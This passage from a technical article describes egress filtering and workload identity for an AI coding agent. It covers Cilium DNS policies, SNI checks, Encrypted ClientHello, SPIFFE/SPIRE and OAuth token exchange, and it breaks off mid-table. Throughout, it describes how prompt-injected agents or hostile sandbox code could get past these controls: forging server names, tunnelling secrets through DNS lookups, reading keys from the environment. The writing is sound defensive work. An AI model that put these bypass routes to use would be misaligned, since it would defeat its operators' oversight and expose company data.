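Current versions of Cilium learn addresses as workloads ask for them. For the coding agent, the policy would look like this in shortened form:

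```
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
applies to: pods with the label app=coding-agent
allow:
  - to the cluster's DNS service, port 53,
      for lookups of builds.internal and packages.internal
  - to the name builds.internal, port TCP 443
  - to the name packages.internal, port TCP 443
```

According to Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies*, the rules then work as follows:

1. The first rule sends the agent's lookups through a DNS proxy that Cilium runs on each machine. When curl asks for packages.internal, the proxy checks the name and passes the question on.
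2. The proxy reads the reply and records 10.20.0.12 with its TTL.
3. Cilium generates an ordinary address rule from the name rule, for the same pods, and adds 10.20.0.12 to it.
4. curl calls connect(), and the address rule admits the connection.
5. When the TTL runs out, Cilium drops the address, unless a connection is still using it.

In Cilium, these rules are meant for servers outside the cluster. If the registry ran in a pod on the same cluster, the operator would select it by label instead.

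Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies* tests a policy that permits only api.github.com. A request to that name succeeded, and one to support.github.com timed out after five seconds. When the policy permitted *.github.com instead, requests to support.github.com and gist.github.com succeeded but one to github.com did not, because the pattern requires exactly one label before github.com.

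In the first test, the two GitHub sites were distinguishable only because they had different addresses. Once Cilium has learned an address, it no longer uses the name, and according to its documentation, name rules have all the limitations of address rules. Fox (2023), in *Application-Layer Egress Control in Kubernetes*, gives the example of two APIs behind one gateway that share an address. If the company put packages.internal and a file-sharing service behind the same load balancer, a rule for the registry would admit the agent to both. Resolving names in advance has the same weakness. To avoid this, the operator can give the registry its own address or add a control that reads the server name or the request.

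The method also depends on correct DNS answers. Cilium fills its address rules from all the replies it observes on a machine, so another pod's lookup can add an address to the coding agent's rule. Every pod on the machine should therefore use only a resolver that the operator trusts. An agent can't add an address to its rule by sending encrypted lookups to an outside resolver, because the proxy never reads the replies.

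Addresses that change quickly cause smaller problems. By default, Cilium keeps up to 50 addresses per name for each pod, a limit the operator can raise. It discards the oldest unused addresses first, so a program that reuses an old DNS answer may be blocked from connecting. Cilium also keeps allowing an address while a connection to it remains open, even if the name now resolves to a different address. Short-lived sandboxes limit how long that can last.

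The DNS proxy is part of Cilium's agent program, so if that program stops, lookups through the proxy fail, which is safe but interrupts work. Cilium's *Standalone DNS Proxy (alpha)* shows an experimental separate proxy that kept answering for permitted names and refusing others while the main program was down. Microsoft's *Implementing In-Kernel toFQDN Policies with Cilium & eBPF* (2025) explores reading DNS replies in the kernel. The difficulties it lists include handling wildcards, following aliases from one name to another, and writing loops that the eBPF verifier will accept. It leaves encrypted DNS as an open question.

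### Reading the server name

One machine can host many sites, each with its own certificate. As Bortzmeyer (2026) explains in *RFC 9849 : TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, the server needs the requested site's name to choose the certificate, so the client sends the name before encryption begins. A firewall on the path can read this field, which is called Server Name Indication (SNI).

AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* applies this to agents on Amazon's cloud platform. The agent's browser runs in a private subnet with no direct internet access, and the routing tables send its traffic through AWS Network Firewall. For a connection to the package registry, the firewall lets the TCP connection open, waits for the ClientHello, and compares the SNI field with its list. It forwards the traffic if the name matches and drops it otherwise. For unencrypted HTTP, it reads the Host header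 of the request.

AWS warns against a default firewall action that drops the opening TCP packet, because the ClientHello would then never arrive. If the firewall lets that packet through, an unapproved server receives a connection attempt but no request. Gopalakrishna's kernel-based design avoids this by redirecting the connection to a local program, which reads the ClientHello before anything reaches the destination.

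Server-name inspection still works when a site's IP address changes, and it can distinguish two sites behind one load balancer. However, the client writes the SNI field, and the firewall has no proof that the name is true. The server proves its name with a certificate, but TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, so a passive firewall can't read it. AWS acknowledges that its firewall filters traffic by these headers and not by IP address, so manipulated headers could get traffic past the filter.

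How much this matters depends on the adversary. An honest agent that follows an injected link will use an ordinary program such as curl, which copies the name from the link into the ClientHello, and the firewall will block it. Hostile code in the sandbox can write any name it likes. Against hostile code, the filter has to check that the name and the address agree:

```
# answers: addresses that the company's resolver
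#          returned for each name, within their TTL

function check_hello(address, server_name):
    if server_name is missing:
        return DROP
    if server_name not in allowed_names:
        return DROP
    if address not in answers[server_name]:
        return DROP
    return FORWARD
```

This check requires a connection that names packages.internal to go to an address that belongs to packages.internal. AWS suggests a weaker remedy, adding DNS filtering so that the agent can't look up a blocked domain and then connect directly to its address. DNS filtering helps only if the agent has no other way to learn the address, and an injected instruction could contain it.

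The agreement check still can't separate sites that share an address. The name in the ClientHello and the address may both belong to the registry while the encrypted request is for another site on the same server. If the operator runs that server, the server can refuse requests in which the two names differ. Otherwise, an egress proxy has to decrypt the request and decide whether to allow it.

### Names hidden by Encrypted ClientHello

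Anyone on the network path can read the SNI field and learn which sites a user visits. Encrypted ClientHello (ECH) prevents this. RFC 9849, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), specifies ECH and became a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force in March 2026.

A hosting provider that supports ECH publishes a public key, usually in the DNS records of the sites it hosts. The client prepares two ClientHello messages. It uses the provider's key to encrypt the inner one, which contains the real server name. The outer one carries the encrypted inner message along with harmless values, including a public name for the provider. If the provider can decrypt the inner message, the handshake continues with the real name. If it can't, the handshake continues with the outer message, and the client sends no application data but can retry with an updated key.

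With Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a firewall on the path can identify which provider the client is using, but not which of the provider's sites. ECH doesn't hide the destination address, or the DNS lookup unless the client also encrypts its DNS traffic. Filters that resolve names in advance or watch DNS answers therefore still work, though they still can't distinguish between sites that share an address.

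A connection hides its server name only if the client implements ECH and has the provider's key. Rescorla and colleagues note that deployment requires changes to both clients and servers, so the standard's date doesn't show how widely ECH is used. The presence of the ECH field doesn't show that a connection is hiding its server name, because clients without a key may send a dummy field so that real uses don't stand out. A firewall that dropped every message with the field would therefore block ordinary connections too.

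An allow-list handles ECH better than a block-list. If the provider's public name isn't on the allow-list, the firewall drops the connection, whereas a block-list lets it through because the forbidden name never appears. The operator should not add the provider's public name to get a failing site working again, since that would admit every site the provider hosts. The client supplies the outer name, and the standard doesn't require the server to check it, so the agreement check is still useful.

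The operator can turn ECH off so that permitted sites work with a name-reading firewall. Rescorla and colleagues mention central settings that disable it in a company's managed clients. Hostile code can ignore these settings. The company's resolver can also leave the ECH keys out of its replies, although a client may already have a key from elsewhere. Cilium's DNS rules can't withhold only those keys, because they match the name in a lookup and not the type of record requested, according to Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies*. A proxy that terminates the encryption doesn't need the hidden name, because it sends its own ClientHello to the server, but the client has to trust the proxy's certificate. The problem doesn't arise for packages.internal, because the company decides whether to publish a key.

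### DNS as an outbound channel

A DNS lookup can carry data out even if no connection follows. When a program looks up a name outside the company, the resolver usually has to forward the query to a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner can read the whole name, including any part the agent made up. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* warns that an attacker could trick an agent into encoding customer records or API keys in such names, a technique known as DNS tunnelling. Lookups through Amazon's own resolver don't pass through AWS Network Firewall, so even a strict list of permitted domains in the firewall doesn't affect them.

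The usual first measure is to pin lookups to one resolver. Gopalakrishna's eBPF programs allow UDP datagrams to port 53 of the cluster's resolver and refuse all other UDP destinations with a permission error. They don't hold lookups for approval, because that would delay every one. The coding agent's allow-list has the same effect and also covers DNS over TCP. Pinning prevents the agent from sending lookups directly to an unapproved server and gives the operator one place to log and filter them. The approved resolver can still forward a query to such a server, however, and Gopalakrishna lists covert channels inside permitted DNS traffic as an unsolved problem.

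Restricting which names the resolver will look up closes most of this gap, provided it refuses forbidden names before forwarding the query. The coding agent needs two exact names, and the company's resolver can answer both itself, so no outside server receives the query. The agent also can't put data into a fixed name. A wildcard weakens the restriction because the agent can then choose part of the name, which the domain's owner can read. Operators should permit wildcards only under domains whose owners they would trust with the data.

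Published examples often don't restrict which names can be looked up. Cilium's tutorial and Podala Narasimha's sample policy both limit connections to a few names but use an asterisk to allow lookups of any name. Replacing the asterisk with the names the agent needs is a small change.

When an agent has to look up names that nobody can list in advance, for instance to research a question on the open web, the operator can limit the rate of lookups. A DNS name holds at most 255 bytes, so an agent limited to 60 lookups a minute can send out at most about 15 kilobytes a minute in names. At that rate, 10 megabytes of source code would take nearly 11 hours to leave, which gives monitoring time to raise an alarm. A rate limit does not protect an API key, which fits in a single lookup, so it is better to keep keys out of the sandbox.

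AWS also offers an advanced version of its DNS firewall that uses machine learning to recognise tunnelling, and its monitoring service, GuardDuty, raises an alert when a virtual machine appears to be sending data through DNS. AWS's post gives no detection rates for either. For an agent that needs only a few domain names, listing them exactly is simpler and doesn't depend on a classifier.

### Managed services in 2026

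Cloud providers now sell most of these controls as ready-made products, which differ mainly in what they inspect. AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026) describes a search tool for agents, and GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* describes a firewall for coding agents such as GitHub Copilot CLI. Podala Narasimha compares the name-based policies of the large managed Kubernetes services.

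| Service | What it checks | What it doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Network Firewall with a domain list | Server name in the ClientHello; Host line in unencrypted HTTP | Whether name and address agree; encrypted requests, unless the operator turns on TLS inspection |
| AWS Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall | Names in lookups through Amazon's resolver | Lookups through other resolvers; connections made without a lookup |
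| AWS web search tool | Domains and publication dates of search results, with up to 100 domains per list | Connections that the agent's code opens itself |
| Name filtering on Azure's Kubernetes service | Connections to permitted names, through Cilium | Content of encrypted requests |
| FQDNNetworkPolicy on Google's Kubernetes service | Up to 50 resolved addresses per name | Which site on a shared address the agent wants |
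| GitHub Next's firewall | Domains of HTTP and HTTPS requests | URL paths in encrypted requests, unless it intercepts TLS |

Azure charges extra for its name filtering, and Podala Narasimha cites Microsoft's warning that it may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. The standard network plugin on Amazon's Kubernetes service has no name-based rules, so operators have to install Cilium or route traffic through an egress proxy.

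In May 2026 Amazon added support for Chrome's enterprise policies to its agent browser (AWS, *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies*, 2026). These policies can stop the browser from visiting unapproved domains or saving passwords. Like other checks inside a single tool, they don't apply if the agent instead runs a script that uses curl.

AWS Network Firewall can also sort sites by category, and since January 2026 one category has covered generative AI services, according to AWS (2026). Categories are useful to a company that wants to keep its staff off unapproved chatbots, but they suit the coding agent less well, because allowing a whole category would let the agent reach many servers it doesn't need.

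By default, AWS Network Firewall applies its domain rules only to traffic from the private network it's installed in. A company that routes several private networks through one firewall has to list the others' address ranges, or their traffic bypasses the domain rules without any error. Rule changes take a few minutes to spread, so a test run right after an update may still reflect the old list.

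The sample allow-list in AWS's post shows how much access a single domain name can allow. It includes .pypi.org and .pythonhosted.org, which an agent needs to install Python packages, and .amazonaws.com, which it needs for Amazon's services. AWS points out that the last entry also lets the agent reach public storage buckets and other endpoints that any Amazon customer can create. An attacker could create one. AWS recommends removing the entry and connecting to its services through private endpoints. The operator can attach a policy to the storage endpoint that refuses any bucket outside the company's organisation, so access depends on who owns the bucket rather than on its domain name.

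## How a running workload proves its identity

The build service has to recognise the coding agent before it answers, and a network address is poor evidence of identity. The usual alternative is a secret, such as an API key, that an operator puts in a file or an environment variable and the agent sends with each request. Any program that can read the key can copy it, and the copy works from any machine until someone replaces the key. The risk is greater with agents, because an injected instruction to print the environment may be enough to expose every key in it.

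Even with the key in a vault, a server that gives secrets to authorised programs, the agent needs another credential to prove its identity to the vault. Each credential seems to require an earlier one, which is called the bootstrap problem.

The solution is to end the chain with an observation instead of a secret. The cloud provider records which machines it created, and each machine's kernel records which processes it is running. Trusted software can look up both records, so the program doesn't have to present anything. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identities issued this way, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production.

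### The SPIFFE ID

A workload's name in this system is a SPIFFE ID. The coding agent's could be:

```
spiffe://company.example/agents/coding-agent
```

The first part, company.example, is the trust domain, the set of workloads whose identities one signing authority certifies. The operator chooses the path after it. According to SPIFFE's core specification, nobody allocates trust domain names centrally, so two organisations can pick the same one. Each has its own signing keys, so neither could impersonate the other's workloads, but they couldn't connect their systems. Basing the name on an internet domain the company owns avoids duplicate names.

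A SPIFFE ID is only a name, so any workload could claim it. To prove that the ID is its own, a workload presents a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), which the trust domain's authority signs. An SVID is either an X.509 certificate, the kind that TLS uses, or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed piece of text.

### Attesting the machine and then the process

SPIRE has a server that signs identities and a program that runs on each machine that hosts workloads. SPIRE calls this program an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI, so "node program" is a less confusing name. A machine in a cluster is usually called a node.

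Before the coding agent can get an SVID, the operator registers it with the server. SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* describes an entry with three parts:

```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://company.example/agents/coding-agent
Parent ID:  spiffe://company.example/nodes/sandbox-hosts
Selectors:  k8s:ns:agents
            k8s:sa:coding-agent
```

The parent ID determines which machines may run the workload. The selectors are properties that SPIRE can check, here the Kubernetes namespace (a named section of the cluster) and the service account (the account under which Kubernetes runs a pod). If the company runs its cluster on Amazon's cloud, the process described in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* goes like this:

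1. The node program starts and obtains an identity document for its machine from AWS. It sends the document to the SPIRE server, and it checks the server's certificate against a set of authority certificates that the operator installed beforehand.
2. The server asks AWS to confirm the document, then gives the node program an SVID of its own. This is node attestation.
3. The server sends the node program the registration entries for that machine. The node program requests a certificate for each entry, the server signs them, and the node program keeps them ready.
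4. The coding agent's container starts, and a program in it connects to the node program's local socket, called the Workload API. It presents no credential.
5. The node program asks the kernel which process is calling. Linux returns the process, user and group IDs, as the certificate company Evertrust explains in its guide. The node program then asks the kubelet, Kubernetes' own program on the machine, which pod and service account the process belongs to. This is workload attestation.
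6. The node program compares these facts with its entries. According to Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE*, the caller must match every selector in an entry. If the coding agent does, it receives its SVID and the private key that goes with it.

A hostile program can't claim another service account in step 5, because the kernel and the kubelet supply the facts that identify it. *workload identity in a hurry* (2026) emphasises that the workload never presents a password.

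Machines outside Amazon's cloud need other evidence for the first two steps. Azure and Google Cloud supply their own documents, Kubernetes can supply a signed token for the node program, and a physical machine can use a key stored in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. If none of these is available, the operator can install a join token, though this is a stored secret. The token works only once, so a thief would have to use it before the node program does.

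The node program holds the SVIDs and keys for every workload registered to its machine, including workloads that aren't running, so an attacker who takes over the host can use all of them. The parent ID limits the damage by restricting which machines can obtain each identity. If only sandbox machines can obtain the coding agent's identity, and they can obtain no others, taking over one doesn't expose the payroll system's identities.

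Attestation also depends on how carefully the operator writes the entries. NHIMG's *SPIFFE attestation*, from a group that studies identities for software, warns that outdated selectors and overly broad entries give identities to the wrong workload. For example, an entry whose only selector is a namespace matches every pod in that namespace. As with the egress filter, the operator can test for this by requesting the identity from inside a pod that shouldn't receive it.

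### The certificate and its renewal

The coding agent's certificate contains these fields:

```
Subject Alternative Name   URI: spiffe://company.example/agents/coding-agent
Public key                 matches the private key delivered with the SVID
Validity                   14:00 to 15:00 today
Basic Constraints          CA: false
Key Usage (critical)       digitalSignature
Extended Key Usage         client and server authentication
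Issuer and signature       the signing authority of company.example
```

SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* requires exactly one URI in the certificate, because a workload with two names would complicate access rules and audits. "CA: false" means the holder can't use the certificate to issue others. The entry for client and server authentication lets the workload both make and accept connections. The standard also permits ordinary DNS names, so the build service's certificate can contain builds.internal alongside its SPIFFE ID.

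By default, an X.509 SVID lasts an hour and a JWT SVID five minutes, according to Evertrust. The node program replaces certificates before they expire, and workloads don't have to restart (KubeDojo's *Module 4.8*). The SPIFFE ID stays the same when the certificate changes, so the build service doesn't need reconfiguring. Curity's *Using Subject Alternative Names to Authenticate OAuth Clients* recommends identifying clients by this URI for that reason.

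Short certificate lifetimes limit how long a stolen key is useful, but they also determine how quickly the operator can revoke access. If the operator deletes the coding agent's registration entry, the agent can't renew its certificate, but the last one can remain valid for up to an hour. The build service needs its own way to block a SPIFFE ID immediately. It also has to close the agent's open connections, because TLS checks the certificate only during the handshake.

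A JWT SVID is useful when a load balancer between the agent and the build service terminates the TLS connection. The agent sends the token inside the request, and the service reads the SPIFFE ID from it. But a JWT SVID is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it. If the agent can connect directly, the certificate is better evidence of identity because the agent must also prove that it holds the private key.

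### What each side checks in mutual TLS

When the coding agent connects to the build service, the service sends its certificate and asks for the agent's. Each side also signs the handshake with its private key. Each side then makes the following checks on the certificate it received. Most of them come from the X.509 SVID standard, but the signature check is part of TLS.

| Check | What fails it |
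|---|---|
| Read the trust domain in the SPIFFE ID and select that domain's authority certificates | A certificate signed by another domain's authority |
| Follow the signatures up to one of those authorities, and check the dates | A forged or expired certificate |
| Confirm that there is exactly one URI, that it starts with spiffe:// and that it has a path | A certificate with several names, or with a trust domain but no workload |
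| Confirm that the certificate isn't a signing certificate | An authority's own certificate used as if it belonged to a workload |
| Verify the handshake signature with the certificate's public key | A copied certificate without its private key |
| Compare the SPIFFE ID with the identities expected on this connection | A genuine workload that has no business there |

As the last check, each side decides whether to accept the other's SPIFFE ID, because SPIFFE doesn't specify which identities to expect. The build service would accept the coding agent's ID, and the agent would accept only `spiffe://company.example/services/builds`. Ordinary curl checks the server's DNS name instead, so checking the SPIFFE ID requires a library or local proxy that supports it.

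The agent's half of the check detects an unverified proxy. If someone redirects the connection to a proxy, the proxy can forward the build service's certificate but can't sign the handshake, so the agent's client disconnects. The client also rejects the proxy's own certificate, which doesn't contain the expected name. These checks protect an honest agent, but hostile code in the sandbox can skip them and talk to any proxy it can reach, so the egress filter has to block those connections. The build service is still protected, because a proxy without an approved identity can't complete the service's half of the handshake.

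Configuration mistakes can weaken the checks. *SPIFFE Certificate Validator* describes how Envoy, a widely used proxy, selects authorities by trust domain, which stops one domain from issuing identities in another. Envoy's validator can also be set to accept expired certificates, which would defeat the purpose of hourly renewal. *SPIFFE trust domain* covers a less visible fault in ztunnel, a proxy that handles connections for the workloads on a machine. Suppose a company's production and staging domains have separate authorities, both with certificates from the same company-wide root. By default, ztunnel checks only that a certificate leads back to a trusted root, so it would accept a certificate with a production name issued by the staging authority. A strict setting also requires an authority in the chain to belong to the domain that the workload claims.

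### Identities from Kubernetes and the cloud

A company that runs everything in one cluster may not need SPIRE. Kubernetes can write a signed service-account token into a file in the pod and replace it before it expires. The token includes its intended recipient, known as the audience, so the build service can reject one meant for another service. Podala Narasimha recommends a separate service account for every agent and every class of tool server, with short-lived tokens for a single audience. Pods that don't call the Kubernetes API shouldn't receive its default token.

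Workload identity federation extends this to services outside the cluster. According to *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026), Google Cloud introduced the term in 2021, and other providers have since adopted the practice. The cloud provider checks a token from the company's own issuer against that issuer's public keys, then returns a short-lived credential for the provider's services. An administrator has to register each issuer beforehand, but the pod doesn't need to store a permanent cloud key.

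| Identity | Evidence behind it | What the workload presents | Risk if hostile code reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.509 SVID | Node and workload attestation | Certificate and a signature with its private key | A thief who also copies the key can use it until the certificate expires |
| JWT SVID | Node and workload attestation | Signed token for a stated audience | A thief can replay it to that audience until it expires |
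| Kubernetes service-account token | The pod's service account | Signed token for a stated audience | As above |
| Federated cloud identity | A token from an issuer that the cloud provider accepts | Short-lived cloud credential | A thief can use its cloud permissions until it expires |

The systems also work together. SPIRE can use a Kubernetes token as evidence about a machine, and the service mesh Istio exchanges a pod's service-account token for a certificate that contains a SPIFFE ID. A service-account token would be enough to identify the coding agent to its two internal services. SPIRE adds proof that the caller holds a key, lets the agent verify the service in the same way, and works on machines outside the cluster, but the company has to run the SPIRE server and protect its signing keys.

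### Evidence from hardware

SPIRE's workload attestation is only as reliable as the kernel that supplies its information about the workload. An attacker with administrator rights on the host can falsify that information or read the keys. Hardware attestation moves part of the trust to the processor.

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory so that the host can't read it. The processor can also sign a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software the virtual machine started with. In the standard terms, which Segat summarises, the virtual machine is the attester and provides the signed measurement as evidence. A verifier compares the measurement with reference values for approved software. A relying party, such as an identity server, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to issue an identity.

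The links between such evidence and SPIFFE are still immature. Segat describes an experimental plugin that lets SPIRE issue identities on a machine only if Keylime, a tool that checks machines through their TPMs, approves the machine's state. Two Internet-Drafts propose ways to carry hardware evidence with a workload's identity, but no standards group has adopted either.

Speed is another difficulty. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, puts the time for one remote attestation at 200 milliseconds or more, which is too slow to repeat for every action. The EHV design attests once per period, 60 seconds in its healthcare example, and halts the agent if it can't renew the result. It also ties the measurement to the agent's access token, so a hostile process on the host can't reuse the token. Sharma checked the design with a formal model but hasn't yet tested its performance on the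 hardware it assumes.

For the coding agent, hardware attestation could show that the sandbox started from the approved image and that the host can't read its keys. It wouldn't cover a library the agent installs after startup, because the installation doesn't change the startup measurement. Evidence from one machine can also be accepted for a connection from another unless something binds the evidence to the connection, as channel-bound attestation does in a system called Grimlock.

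### Several programs with one identity

SPIRE can tell callers apart only by the properties in its selectors. The coding agent's entry specifies a namespace and a service account, so every process in the pod that can reach the Workload API matches it. That includes the agent's software, the shell, a script the agent has just written, and any tool server (a program that performs operations for the agent) in the same pod. Identical copies of the pod also share the identity. The node program keeps one SVID per entry, so two copies on one machine can receive the same private key.

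*Agent Identity and Access Management*, published by the networking company Solo.io, describes four copies of a trading agent that share one identity. The copies run the same code but behave differently because they have built up different contexts. One of them starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m., within its permissions and with valid credentials. If the log records only the shared identity, an auditor can't tell which copy made the trades. Revoking a shared account also cuts off every agent that uses it, as DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* points out.

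Narrower selectors help somewhat. SPIRE can check a process's user ID or container image, which separates the agent from a tool server in another container. Separating the agent from its own child processes is much harder, because a Python script written by the agent runs under the same user and often in the same interpreter. Even if the node program rejects the script's request, the script may be able to read the key from a file or the agent's memory.

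Callers inside a virtual machine are even harder for the host to tell apart. Edera runs containers in small virtual machines that it calls zones, and one of its selectors matches every caller in a zone. Finer selectors depend on facts from inside the virtual machine, which hostile code can falsify if it takes over the guest kernel. The virtual machine boundary, which also isolates the code, therefore best supports a separate identity.

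One remedy is to give each session its own sandbox and its own SPIFFE ID:

```
spiffe://company.example/agents/coding-agent/session/7f3a
spiffe://company.example/agents/coding-agent/session/81c2
```

The log then shows which session sent a request, and the operator can revoke one session without stopping the others. Diagrid, which sells software for running distributed applications, instead sees it as an advantage that a SPIFFE ID stays the same when a workload restarts or grows to ten copies, since access rules then don't need to change. A hierarchical name can serve both purposes, because the build service can grant permissions to everything under `/agents/coding-agent/` and record the full ID in its log. Janssen Project's *SPIFFE client auth* describes a login server that already supports this kind of matching by accepting wildcards in a client's registered ID.

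Prakash argues that SPIRE suits short-lived agents badly because it needs dedicated servers and takes too long to issue certificates. The need for servers is a fair objection for a small company. The objection about delay is weaker when the operator starts sandboxes ahead of time, because SPIRE can issue certificates for registered workloads before they request them. Podala Narasimha mentions pools of ready sandboxes to reduce waiting. Each sandbox could start with an unused identity that the operator assigns to one session and then discards.

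The other remedy is to put programs with different permissions in different pods, each with its own service account. The agent's software, each class of tool server and the sandbox for generated code would each get their own pod. Podala Narasimha would give the sandbox no service-account token at all. This is the safest arrangement for code that nobody has reviewed, provided the operator doesn't make the Workload API available in the sandbox either. The code can still do useful work by sending its requests through a program that has an identity.

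### When a proxy holds the key

That program is often a sidecar, a proxy that runs next to the agent in the same pod. The agent sends the sidecar an ordinary request. The sidecar opens the mutual TLS connection to the build service and signs the handshake with its own private key. The agent's code needs no changes and never handles the key.

Hostile code in the agent's container can then use the identity only through the sidecar. It can't copy the key and impersonate the agent from another machine, and it loses access when the sandbox stops. However, the Workload API doesn't require a password, so the code can request the key directly if its container can reach the socket and matches the selectors. To prevent this, the operator should keep the socket out of that container and write selectors that match only the sidecar. Edera can also deliver the identity as files, which is convenient for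 older software, but an agent can read those files if they are in its own container.

The drawback of this protection, according to NHIMG's *SPIFFE for AI agents exposes the gap between identity and control*, is that the build service now identifies the proxy rather than the process that made the request. Any program that can send requests to the proxy acquires its identity, whether it is the agent's software, an installed library or an injected script. If several agents share one proxy, the certificate doesn't distinguish between them. NHIMG advises against proxies where the operator needs to hold individual processes accountable.

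For the coding agent, a private proxy for each session seems the better compromise. The certificate can't distinguish the agent from its own scripts, but that distinction would offer little protection because the agent can run any script. A shared proxy needs another way to identify the agent behind it. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which certificates identify only the long-running services, while a signed token identifies the agent and the user it acts for. The receiving service checks both, so an attacker with a stolen token also needs a valid certificate. Red Hat puts users in the token because SPIRE is designed for workloads that register when they are deployed, and people log in and out too often for that.

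A request that passes through several services loses information in a similar way. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that mutual TLS authenticates only the two ends of a connection. If the coding agent calls a tool server, which then calls the build service, the build service receives the tool server's certificate, not the coding agent's. The request itself therefore has to include evidence of where it began.

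### What identity does not prove

A prompt injection doesn't change the coding agent's certificate. The agent still runs in the approved container under the approved service account, so SPIRE keeps renewing its identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that knowing what a workload is was enough for conventional software, but that an agent's behaviour matters too. Otsuka and colleagues write that a workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". It doesn't cover the model's weights, its system prompt or what it will do next.

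South suggests adding the agent's model, version and capabilities to its identity so that services can judge the risk. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) also considers SPIFFE a workable base that needs agent-specific attributes. These attributes would help a service refuse a model the company has withdrawn, but they need supporting evidence. Many agents call a model on another company's servers, and no local kernel can confirm which model produced the answer. SPIFFE's specification also advises against putting facts that may change into an SVID, because they remain there until it expires. The build service would get more current information by checking a registry at the time of the request.

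Perfect information about the model wouldn't be enough to predict its next action. *aiAuthZ* (2026) identifies a more practical gap in existing systems, which attach identity to a workload, a session or a token but not to each tool call.

A separate limit, according to South, is that SPIFFE relies on control of the infrastructure. The company can attest its own machines, but an outside service cannot inspect them and must decide whether to trust the company's signing authority. Trust domains can exchange authority certificates, but Segat points out that the resulting trust covers the whole domain rather than one workload. Neither limit affects the coding agent's two services, since both belong to the company.

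The criticism is correct, but workload identity is still needed because several other controls depend on it. To limit the coding agent to read access, the build service must be able to distinguish the agent from the program that publishes builds. South makes a similar case for attribution. In many systems today, an agent's API call looks the same in the logs as its user's, and separate identities would show who authorised an action and which agent performed it. They also let an operator remove a compromised agent from every connected service without locking out the user. Many organisations can't yet do this. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

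## How an identity becomes permission to call an API

When the mutual TLS handshake finishes, the build service has authenticated the caller as session 7f3a of the coding agent. It still has to determine whether that session may read build 4127. The company could give the build service a list of SPIFFE IDs and the operations each may perform. That is enough for a nightly job that always does the same work on its own behalf, but not for an agent that works for many people, because what the agent may do should depend on who asked it.

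OAuth 2.0, a widely used framework for delegated access, moves much of this decision to an authorization server. The server checks who is calling and on whose behalf, then issues an access token that permits certain operations on a particular service for a short time. The build service checks the token on each request.

### Exchanging an identity for an access token

Suppose Dana, a developer on the payments team, asks the coding agent why build 4127 failed. A sidecar in a separate container holds the agent's private key. The call then goes like this:

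1. Dana logs in through her browser and approves the session. The authorization server gives the sidecar a token that represents her.
2. The sidecar obtains the session's certificate and a JWT SVID from SPIRE. The audience of the JWT SVID is the authorization server.
3. The sidecar sends Dana's token and the JWT SVID to the authorization server and asks for permission to read builds.
4. The authorization server verifies both, checks that this agent may act for Dana, and returns an access token.
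5. The agent runs curl, which sends an ordinary request for build 4127 to the sidecar. The sidecar adds the access token and forwards the request to builds.internal over mutual TLS.
6. The build service checks the token and returns the record.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), forbids giving the language model access to any of these credentials, because a prompt injection could make the model reveal them. The sidecar meets that requirement.

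Steps 3 and 4 are a token exchange, which the OAuth standard RFC 8693 defines. The request has these parts, laid out here for reading:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.company.example

grant_type          urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token       (Dana's token)
subject_token_type  urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token         (the agent's JWT SVID)
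actor_token_type    urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
resource            https://builds.internal
scope               builds:read
```

The access token that comes back is often a signed JWT. Decoded and slightly shortened, it contains:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://auth.company.example",
  "sub":   "dana@company.example",
  "act":   { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/agents/coding-agent/session/7f3a" },
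  "aud":   "https://builds.internal",
  "scope": "builds:read",
  "iat":   1791381600,
  "exp":   1791381900,
  "cnf":   { "x5t#S256": "hK3v9Qd2..." }
}
```

The subject (sub) is the person whose authority the agent is using, and the actor (act) is the agent. The audience (aud) is the only service that should accept the token, and the scope lists the permitted operations. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and are 300 apart, so the token lasts five minutes. The last field ties the token to the agent's certificate by including the certificate's hash.

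An authorization server can also issue a token without the act field. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation, because the build service can't distinguish the agent from Dana. If the token includes the field, the log shows both the agent and Dana, and the build service can apply rules to each. Dana's own token can list the parties that may act for her, so that a stranger's program can't exchange a copy of it.

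An agent that runs on a schedule, with no user involved, authenticates as itself and becomes the subject. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes a variant for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement of the agent's identity, valid for five minutes in Carleton's example, and the agent exchanges it for an access token at the customer's other services. New agents don't have to be registered with those services. Carleton argues that companies share one credential among all their agents because they would otherwise have to provision each agent separately. The proposal is an early draft, and many of its sections are still unwritten.

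### Five checks on every request

The build service should answer only if all of these conditions hold:

```
    the signature is valid
AND the audience is builds.internal
AND the token has not expired
AND the caller's key matches the one in the token
AND the operation is within the scope
```

One failure is enough for a refusal, so each condition stops a different misuse. The table follows five requests that use Dana's token.

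| Check | Agent reads build 4127 | Agent deletes build 4127 | Agent sends the token to packages.internal | Thief sends a copy from another machine | Agent reads the build at 14:06, after expiry |
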